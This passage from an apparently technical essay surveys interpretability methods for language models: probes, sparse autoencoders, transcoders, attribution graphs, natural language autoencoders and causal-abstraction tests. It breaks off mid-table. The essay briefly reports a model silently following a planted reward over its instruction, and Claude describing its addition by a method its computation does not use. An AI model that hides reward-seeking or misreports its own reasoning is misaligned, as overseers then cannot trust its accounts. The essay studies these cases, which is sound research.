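But 8% of a large number can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other dense families tested. The paper doesn't test Cammarata's 90%, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

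If all 286,000 neurons had correct labels, a researcher could list everything the model detected before it chose Ana. The list might include her experience, Ben's reference and a comparison of the two, but the researcher would still have to trace the connections to find out whether the reference affected the choice. Tigges and colleagues have started tracing which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output. Arora and colleagues have built an automated method for finding whole circuits of neurons.

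## Do features and attribution graphs show the procedure or only what is represented?

Labelling neurons is only one way to find out what a model detects before it makes a judgement. Researchers have built several other tools for reading activations, and they have used them to explain how large language models reach particular answers. The tools differ in what they recover and in how much anyone can conclude from them before intervening on the model:

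| Tool | What it recovers | What it supports without an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A property that the researcher chose in advance | The activations contain the information |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of features that together rebuild an activation | The activations contain the information, if the features' names are right |
| Transcoder with attribution graph | Features, and how strongly each influenced later ones on one input | A hypothesis about the route from input to output |
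| Natural language autoencoder | A description of an activation in English | The description helps to identify the activation |

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers must choose in advance what a probe looks for, but a sparse autoencoder learns its own set of candidate features. It is a separate network that takes in an activation (here, all the numbers at one layer and one position in the text) and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set it learned in training. Each direction is a candidate feature.

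Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this training rewards accurate reconstruction from few directions, whether or not anyone can understand those directions. A person or another model names each feature later by describing what the texts that activate it most have in common. Researchers check a name by using it to predict where the feature will be active, but a name can pass this check even if it describes something that merely tends to accompany the feature.

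Researchers test whether a feature affects the output by steering the model, which means adding more of the feature's direction to the activations during a forward pass. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made a model fixate on the bridge. This is evidence that the model uses the feature, but it reveals little about the steps the model follows. A network that follows Procedure A and one that follows Procedure B could both have a feature for "Ana has experience and Ben doesn't", and strengthening it would favour Ana in both.

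### From features to a graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one layer, but not how they produce the activations at the next. Transcoders are meant to capture that step by imitating a layer of neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders were at least as readable and accurate as sparse autoencoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

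*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders with sparse autoencoders in a setting where the true features are known. The directions the transcoder wrote had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder. According to the paper, a sparse autoencoder can rebuild an activation from any convenient directions because it receives that same activation as input. A transcoder has less freedom because it has to reproduce what the layer does to its input.

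*Circuit Tracing* describes Anthropic's method, which builds a "replacement model" by replacing the original model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer. For a given prompt, researchers calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, and keep only the connections that matter most in a diagram called an attribution graph.

Queloz and Beckmann discuss a medical example from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea and high blood pressure. They had the model choose one other symptom to ask about, and its leading answer was visual disturbances.

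This answer is sensible because the case looks like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision. But the model might simply have associated the words in the prompt with the words in the answer. In the attribution graph, the path from prompt to answer passed through features for preeclampsia, while features for a rival diagnosis, a bile duct or gallbladder disorder, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis.

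This is good evidence of an intermediate step in a judgement people might care about. But it covers only one prompt, and it doesn't show how the model weighed the symptoms against one another to favour preeclampsia.

### Why nobody can run an attribution graph

The rule for weighing the symptoms is missing because an attribution graph records how strongly one feature influences another, not the function that combines the inputs. Suppose two features each have a value of 1, and each has an arrow of strength 1 to a third feature. The third feature might add the two values, giving 2, or multiply them, giving 1. Under both rules, a tiny increase in either input raises the result by the same amount, so a graph based on such increases has the same arrows. But if the first feature is set to 0, adding gives 1 and multiplying gives 0, so nobody could calculate the result from the graph alone.

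Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the strengths of the arrows can also be wrong. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one word, a tiny change hardly affects that attention, so the arrow may be weak even though removing the word would have a large effect.

The replacement model is a network, so it can produce outputs, but it only approximates the network researchers want to explain. Anthropic's graphs contain "error" terms for whatever the transcoder fails to capture.

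Interventions help because researchers change a feature taken from the transcoder but observe the effect on the original model. Šekrst and Geld accept that this is a real check, since a misleading transcoder would tend to predict effects that don't appear. They think it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the feature still belongs to the transcoder.

### The same outputs by a different route

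*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of how a transcoder trained to imitate a layer can follow a different procedure. The original layer takes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. Olah trained the transcoder on data in which one particular input, with 1s in the first three places and 0s elsewhere, recurred often. The transcoder developed a unit, with no counterpart in the original layer, that recognised this input and produced the whole output for it at once.

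A simplified version with three inputs, none of them negative, shows what happens. The original layer now passes each number through unchanged. The transcoder has four units, each of which replaces a negative result with zero:

- Three ordinary units, one for each input. Each takes its own input, subtracts half of each of the other two, and writes the result to its own output.
- One memorising unit, which adds up all three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs.

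| Input | Original layer's output | Transcoder's output | Transcoder units active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 |

If the training data consists almost entirely of inputs like those in the first two rows, the transcoder is nearly perfect. It also looks simpler than the original layer, because it uses one active unit for the input 1, 1, 1, where the original uses three neurons. Training rewards this combination of accuracy and few active units. But an attribution graph for 1, 1, 1 would connect all three input values to the first output, although only the first value affects that output in the original layer. The error shows up in the third row, on an input that training hardly covered.

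Olah thinks transcoders usually can't be very wrong, because each one has to produce the right activations after a single layer. He compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same program. When he penalised the transcoder for responding differently from the original layer to small changes in the input, the memorising unit disappeared, although some other units were still slightly wrong. He calls the work very preliminary.

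Cross-layer transcoders weaken the safeguard he describes, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to a late one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small network with a known procedure, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. For example, a network might first work out whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and then whether both are true. With yes/no inputs, only four combinations make both true, so a transcoder could recognise those four directly and skip the middle step. This is a serious problem for using the graph to tell whether a model reasons in steps or looks up the answer.

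### Describing activations in English

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a few lines of text instead of a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one built at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the remaining difference.

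The researchers scored the rebuilt activations on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Scores for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The objective does not require the description to be true or even readable. The descriptions stay in English because the researchers first trained the verbalizer to summarise the preceding text, then penalised it for moving too far from that style.

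Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. Suppose a model follows Procedure B, and the activation contains the totals, 4 for Ana and 3 for Ben. A description that lists only the applicants' qualifications might still be enough to identify the activation, because the reconstructor is a copy of the model's own earlier layers and could work out the totals itself. The description would then omit the step that distinguishes Procedure B from Procedure A.

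Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the descriptions pick up information the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description of the model's activation already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt the activation from both versions. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

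In another test, the prompt asked for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common. This is more convincing than the couplet, because the edit didn't contain the new answer. The researchers interpret the result as a change in what the model believes about its reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, since the edit would affect each of these in the same way.

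The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that appeared at several positions were more often true. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but nobody has an equivalent record of what the model was thinking.

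More training does not reliably make the descriptions more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training went on. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased with more training under the standard method in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, and proposes a different training objective that limits the increase. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested, among other things, whether the descriptions could reveal that a hint had misled a model. All its measures improved early in training, but some of the auditing measures could get worse later.

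Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by other methods, which seems right. In one case, they gave Claude a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and was relying on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this account.

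### Does every judgement use the same axis?

Finding features related to a judgement does not show that they contribute to it. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded which labelled neurons were prominent on 54 moral prompts. About 5% had labels related to ethics. In versions of the trolley problem, where the choice is whether to sacrifice one person to save five, the most active ethics-related neuron typically ranked third, compared with ninth in the more general dilemmas and role-playing scenarios. The researchers did not intervene on any neurons, and they distinguish how common or prominent these neurons are from whether they affect the verdict. A model could also reach a moral judgement through neurons whose labels don't mention ethics.

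Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, did intervene, and they argue for the much bolder claim that models make many kinds of judgement along one shared axis, which represents both what is good and what is true.

Researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked it to support or oppose each one or to rate its support from 0 to 9. At each layer, they found the direction along which the activations just before the answer varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a statement's position along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choice.

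Lu and colleagues then steered the model along this direction in other tasks:

- When the model classified news headlines as positive or negative, steering shifted its answers in the expected direction.
- When it chose between two words, steering affected pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on pairs such as "apple" and "banana".
- When it had to reason before answering a factual question, steering towards the wrong answer often made it write a coherent argument from false premises. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h".

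They found similar effects in all eight models they tested, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

The steering results are good evidence that the direction affects verdicts across quite different tasks. The evidence that goodness and truth share an axis is harder to assess. Lu and colleagues derived a separate truth axis from simple claims about the order of letters, and found that the claims' positions on the two axes correlated at 0.995. But both axes separate true claims from false ones, and two directions that do this well can give highly correlated positions without being the same. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the axes are not identical.

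Even if different judgements do share an axis, the model could reach them by different procedures. Lu and colleagues derived the axis from activations just before the answer, where one would expect the result of a judgement to be represented. A model might support a statement about abortion by weighing several considerations and accept a claim about the alphabet by looking it up, and both results could lie on the same axis. A verdict in Ana's favour could also lie there whether the model had stopped at the first difference or added up points.

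Lu and colleagues also conclude that the axis makes reasoning secondary, so that the model constructs arguments to suit its verdict. Their experiment shows that this can happen when researchers steer the model towards a verdict, but not how often an unsteered model settles on a verdict before writing its reasons.

### Separating a judgement from its expression

A model that judges an answer to be correct might still reply "No" if it was asked whether the answer is incorrect. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the judgement from the reply. In their main experiments, they asked five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters whether a proposed answer was correct, whether one statement followed from another, and whether a response was safe.

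They began with a simple probe, the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.815 when the question was "Is the proposed answer correct?" but only 0.650 when it was "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

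To find out what had interfered, they took the same item under different instructions and subtracted one activation from the other. Since the item was the same, the difference had to come from the instructions. A small number of directions, typically eight, captured most of these differences. The researchers removed those directions from the probe and tested it again on negated questions that they had not used to find them:

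| Negated question | Original probe | Probe after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proposed answer incorrect? | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| Does the statement fail to follow? | 0.504 | 0.827 |
| Is the response unsafe? | 0.480 | 0.891 |

A further test compared the corrected probe's predictions with the models' own answers instead of the correct ones. When a model's answers to the ordinary and negated questions contradicted each other, the probe still predicted its answer to the ordinary question from activations on the negated question, with an AUROC of 0.953. So the model's judgement apparently remained in its activations even when its answer to the negated question contradicted it.

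The original probe could also read the judgement well before the reply. Halfway through the layers, it scored about 0.78 however the researchers phrased the question, and the scores for different phrasings diverged only in later layers. This fits Lu and colleagues' results, since their axis was also most stable across response formats a little over halfway through the layers.

Jang and colleagues state that they have separated judgement from expression in the activations, but have not mechanistically decomposed the model's computation. Adding the original probe's direction to the activations moved the verdict as expected, so the direction can affect the verdict as well as reflect it. They leave for later work whether changing the judgement and changing its expression have distinct effects. The original probe also scored 0.741 before the model was asked anything about correctness. Much of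 what it detects may therefore be left over from producing the answer, perhaps including how sure the model was, rather than the result of a separate judgement.

Someone who wants to know how a model reached its judgement learns from this study roughly where in the network to look.

### How language models add

Addition is a better test of whether these tools can recover steps, because people know several ways to add and can work out what to expect from each. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues reported that language models add with a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number falling in a certain range, and make the matching answers more likely. Together these neurons give the right answer the most support, though no single one determines the sum. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a trigonometric account, in which models place numbers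 on a helix and combine them much as the Clock algorithm does in small networks.

Anthropic's attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two parallel paths. One roughly estimates the total, at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Neither path is enough by itself, and Queloz and Beckmann describe them as complementary parts of one computation, not as two separate methods.

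When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. This method gives the correct answer, 95, but the graph contains no such steps. A reader who had only the answer and the explanation would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to add by getting sums right in training.

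### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thoroughly tested account. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about dates and times, such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that the model arranges the months in a circle, so it might answer by moving six places round that circle.

Feucht and colleagues found that it does something else:

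1. By layer 18, the model has brought the two inputs together at the last position in the prompt. August counts as 8.
2. The neurons in that layer add 6 and 8 to get 14, as they would for an ordinary sum.
3. Later layers convert 14 into February.

They established this with interchange interventions, in which researchers run the model on two prompts and copy part of the activations from one run into the other. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often the output then changes as the proposed procedure predicts. For example, copying the part that represents "October" into the run on "two months after April" should change the output to December. Such swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the neurons of layer 18, but IIA for the month fell by about 80 percentage points just after them, which suggests that the model had by then combined the month with the number.

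The next interventions copied results from one task to another. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a plain sum, made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

The model also represented 9 and 21 differently at this stage, although both lead to September. This is strong evidence against the idea that the model was moving around a circle of 12 points, where 9 and 21 would be the same point.

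The circle of months is a clear case of information that is present but not used for a particular step, so probing alone would have suggested the wrong procedure. Probes detected the circle at the word "August" in every layer examined. At the last position, where the addition takes place, they could not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs.

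The addition does involve circles, but they suit ordinary decimal numbers. Their periods, meaning how far one counts before returning to the start, include 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 5, the sum 14 shares a position with 4, 9, 19 and 24. The circle with period 2 rules out the odd numbers, and the one with period 20 rules out 4 and 24. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, which the model uses for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The neurons fall into groups, each of which computes the sum for one period.

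To test the circles, the researchers took directions they had found on plain sums and used them to change the intermediate total in questions about dates and times. The answers shifted towards the new total, but only when the change was ten times stronger than the model's normal signal. The researchers acknowledge that these directions alone may not fully control what the later layers do.

The account also explains some of the model's mistakes. The model often gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues copied its intermediate result into a plain addition problem, the model produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, which could not be determined from the wrong answer alone.

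### Do the accounts of addition conflict?

These accounts concern different models, so they could all be right even if they described incompatible procedures. Much of the apparent disagreement also comes from describing the computation at different levels. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 4 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' terms, and it is also tuned to a circle with period 10. Claude's two paths can fit the same scheme. A circle with period 10 can determine that the sum "ends in 5", and a circle with a long period provides information like "around 92".

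It is still unclear how a model gets the last digit of a sum. It might have memorised a table of digit pairs, in which 6 and 9 give 5, or it might calculate the digit by a rotation that works for every pair. The graph for 36 + 59 appears to support a table, while the trigonometric account supports rotation. Both methods give the same digit, but damaging them should have different effects. If the model uses a table, removing the entry for 6 and 9 should disrupt 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 but not 36 + 58. If it uses rotation, damaging the part that performs the rotation should disrupt sums with many different last digits.

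## Can several procedures fit the same network equally well?

A well-chosen ablation could settle whether a language model adds by table or by rotation. But if several procedures passed every test that researchers accept, more tests of the same kind would not help. An explanation is identifiable if the accepted tests rule out every other explanation. To find out whether explanations of networks are identifiable, researchers have listed every explanation that fits some very small networks and proved a theorem about networks of any size.

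### Swapping values between two runs

The tests compare a network with a short algorithm. The relation they look for is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use to define what it means for a system to carry out a computation. Suppose a researcher changes something inside the network, lets it finish, and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. Making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running that must give the same result:

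translate(run(changed network)) = run(algorithm with the translated change)

The simplest translation gives each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons and a rule for turning that group's activations into the variable's value. Some neurons can go unassigned.

A small network can illustrate the test. Procedure A begins by checking whether exactly one of Ana and Ben has experience, a function called "exclusive or", or XOR. The network computes XOR with two inner neurons. It has one input per applicant, which is 1 if the applicant has experience and 0 if not. Neuron 1 adds the two inputs. Neuron 2 adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is neuron 1 minus twice neuron 2, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes".

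| Ana | Ben | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (yes) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (yes) |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 (no) |

One algorithm for this task outputs "yes" if at least one applicant has experience but not both do. Neuron 1 could stand for "at least one", which is true when the neuron's value is above 0, and neuron 2 could stand for "both".

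To test neuron 2, we first run the network on a base input, such as the one where only Ana has experience. We then run it on a source input where both do, which sets neuron 2 to 1. Finally, we repeat the base run with neuron 2 held at 1. The output is 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as "no". The same swap in the algorithm leaves "at least one" true and makes "both" true, so the algorithm also answers "no".

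These are the same interchange interventions as in the experiments on months, and IIA is again the share of them on which network and algorithm agree. Four possible inputs give 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of base and source, so for each variable

IIA = (pairs on which network and algorithm agree) / 16

This network scores 1, the maximum, for both variables. Some swaps create states that no real input produces, such as "both" without "at least one", but the network still gives the algorithm's answer.

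A rival algorithm answers "yes" if only Ana has experience or only Ben does. It gives the right answer for every input, so the network's outputs can't rule it out, but swapping values between runs does. In the run where only Ana has experience, replacing the value of "only Ana" with its value from the run where only Ben has experience makes both of the algorithm's variables false, so its answer changes to "no". The network's activations are identical in the two runs, so copying either neuron, or both, changes nothing and the output stays "yes".

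### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how often tests like these leave a single explanation. They began with networks that compute XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons each, which are small enough that they could search every circuit. They searched in two ways, each following a common approach to interpretability.

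Some researchers first locate a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues applied this approach exhaustively. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or". In one network, they found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

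Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for the same network and searched for neurons that could represent their intermediate values. They found 159 assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network and did not let several neurons share a gate.

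Training can reduce the number of procedures that fit a network. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number fell significantly as gates were added, up to about four. They had expected this, because a network with more to do has less spare capacity for duplicates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn very many tasks, but they also have far more neurons. Training to a much lower error made only a modest difference to the number of algorithms that fitted. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

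The researchers could not search a large network completely, so they searched the last few layers of one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. These layers had three neurons each and contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits.

### Different procedures, or one procedure in different places?

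Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. The difference in location matters to someone who wants to edit the network, but much less to someone who wants to know which procedure it follows. Theorists also separate the question of which algorithm a network follows from the question of where it is implemented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one alignment can exist between a given network and a given algorithm.

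Across a larger set of small networks, an average of 2.7 algorithms had a perfect IIA, with about 2.8 assignments each. Location therefore contributes about as much to the count as the choice of algorithm does. Even the 2.7 may be generous, to judge by one XOR network whose results the paper lists in full. The researchers tested 56 logical formulas for XOR on it, and four passed:

| Formula, in words | Perfect assignments |
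|---|---|
| Not both, and at least one | 2 |
| Not (both or neither) | 2 |
| Not (both or neither), and at least one | 4 |
| Not ((both or neither) or neither) | 4 |

The second formula restates the first with the "not" moved, since ruling out "both" and "neither" is the same as requiring at least one and not both. The third adds a redundant check for "at least one", since its first part already rules out "neither". The fourth restates the third in the same way that the second restates the first. All 12 assignments use the same neuron to detect "both". They differ partly in which of two other neurons, apparently duplicates, detects "at least one".

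One sentence could describe all 12: the network works out whether both applicants have experience and whether at least one does, then combines the two results. The other 52 formulas failed, and "only Ana or only Ben" is not among the four that passed. At this level of description, the swaps narrowed the candidates to nearly one procedure. This result comes from one network and may not be typical, but it shows that counting formulas can greatly overstate the number of procedures.

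The much larger counts of circuit readings come from a weaker test, which only requires a reading to match the neurons' activations on ordinary inputs, without swapping any values. For one circuit in the same network, the paper lists 24 readings. In one, a neuron in the second layer activates if "not both" or "neither" is true. In another, the neuron copies "not both". These two readings agree on every real input, because "not both" is always true when neither applicant has experience. A researcher could distinguish them by forcing "neither" on and "not both" off and seeing what the neuron does.

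Other readings divide a neuron's activations at different points. Neuron 1 in the small example has the values 0, 1 and 2. It detects "at least one" if the dividing line is between 0 and 1, and "both" if the line is between 1 and 2. In a larger circuit, either choice can lead to a complete reading. The figure of 910,000 therefore reflects the leniency of the test more than the number of serious candidates. Perfect IIA is harder to achieve but still often leaves more than one formula.

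### Any algorithm, given a free choice of map

So far, each variable has had its own neurons, but trained networks usually spread information over overlapping sets of neurons. Researchers therefore often apply a reversible map, such as a rotation, to the activations and assign the algorithm's variables to the new coordinates. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map so that as many swaps as possible produce the output the algorithm predicts. The maps are nearly always linear, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations, but causal abstraction does not require this.

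Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without that restriction. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as pieces of text can.
2. Different inputs always leave different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
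5. The network already gives the right answers.

Given these conditions, any network matches any algorithm that gives the same answers, because there is always a map between the two under which every swap in the network has the same result as the corresponding swap in the algorithm.

The small XOR network escapes the theorem because it breaks the second assumption. Its inner activations are the same whether only Ana or only Ben has experience, which is why the rival algorithm could fail. Now add a third neuron that copies Ana's input, and give it a weight of zero on the output. The network computes its answers exactly as before, but it meets all five assumptions. The proof then supplies a map under which it follows the rival:

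1. **Recode the activations.** Choose new coordinates so that each one, by itself, identifies the whole input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs on the list. The first coordinate can now stand for "only Ana" and the second for "only Ben", with the third left spare.
2. **Fill in the swaps.** A swap combines coordinates from two different inputs, which no ordinary run does. Nothing has yet determined which activations such a combination should correspond to. So work out what the algorithm would answer, and pick activations from which the network gives that answer. There are always enough of them that no two combinations have to share.
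3. **Move to the next layer.** The spare coordinate carries all the earlier information forward, so the same construction works again.

The rival now passes the swap it failed before, which copies "only Ana" from the run where only Ben has experience into the run where only Ana does. The answer should become "no", so the map converts this combination into activations that produce a "no", such as 0 in neuron 1 and 5 in neuron 2. Yet the third neuron has no effect on the output, and the network cannot be using the difference between Ana and Ben. The map alone carries out the rival procedure, much as the labels did the testing for Chalmers's supposed prime-tester.

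### A perfect score on untrained models

Sutter and colleagues trained maps to test whether those proved to exist can be found in practice. In one task, a network is given two pairs of objects and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the fit to algorithms that compare a pair as an intermediate step got much worse by the third layer, which might suggest that the network has finished using that comparison by then. With more flexible maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so this apparent evidence of where the network uses the comparison disappeared. IIA still exceeded 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

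A further experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not cover this case, because an untrained model can't do the task, so the map had evidently learned to do it.

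Flexible maps can match an untrained model to a procedure it plainly doesn't follow, so a perfect IIA from such a map is very weak evidence. But one algorithm for the pairs task, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed at around 50% IIA with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

The largest Pythia model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers had a nearly perfect score throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. This may mean that the model was gradually computing more of what the map had computed earlier in training. If so, the simplest map that succeeds would be informative, even though success alone is not. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive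 but say they cannot justify it formally.

An obvious precaution is to apply the same method to a random network and compare the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this for interpretability methods generally. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard software reported brain activity related to emotion. In the paper's experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. The probes beat guessing in every layer, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The same comparison would have shown immediately that the perfect scores on Pythia were misleading.

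### Should only simple maps count?

The simplest response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The theorem's construction is far from linear, and in the Pythia experiment the scores for linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough to reveal the expected algorithm in a network trained on the pairs task, where assigning variables directly to neurons had failed. They know of no case of a pretrained large language model storing such a variable non-linearly.

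Small recurrent networks sometimes store information non-linearly, however, and a researcher who allows only linear maps would miss it. Linear maps may also learn part of the task themselves, since Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Nor does the restriction solve the smaller-scale problem, because Méloux and colleagues found their rival explanations by assigning variables directly to neurons without any map, which is already stricter than allowing linear maps.

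Geiger and colleagues respond differently. They accept the theorem and are willing to say that the network carries out the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives a researcher complete control over the variables, but they deny that this is enough for a good explanation. Their example is a system for the pairs task that compares the first pair, separately works out the final answer from all four objects in one step, and never uses the comparison. A reversible map can turn this into a system that compares each pair and then compares the results. The map only has to define "the second pair matches" as "the first comparison agrees with the final answer", and few people would want to explain the system's success that way.

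Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases, which an artificial map is unlikely to do. The Pythia experiments support this view, since IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in an unexpected currency.

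Testing on new cases is a good answer to the theorem, provided the cases really are new. Sutter and colleagues' maps carried over to unseen sentences when the names were familiar. Such testing helps less in choosing between procedures that make the same predictions, such as Procedures A and B on yes/no cues.

### Simplicity, and the parts left out

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, can still leave a tie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example. A network has one yes/no input and two inner neurons, P and Q. Both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is on. If a researcher removes either neuron and keeps the other, the output is still always right. The two smallest explanations, one using only P and the other only Q, are therefore equally simple. Because P and Q are interchangeable, no preference that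 treats them alike can choose between them.

Both are also wrong, as a different intervention shows. Set the input to 0 and force one neuron on:

| Explanation | Right when the rest is removed? | Predicted output with P forced on | Predicted output with Q forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | yes | 1 | 0 |
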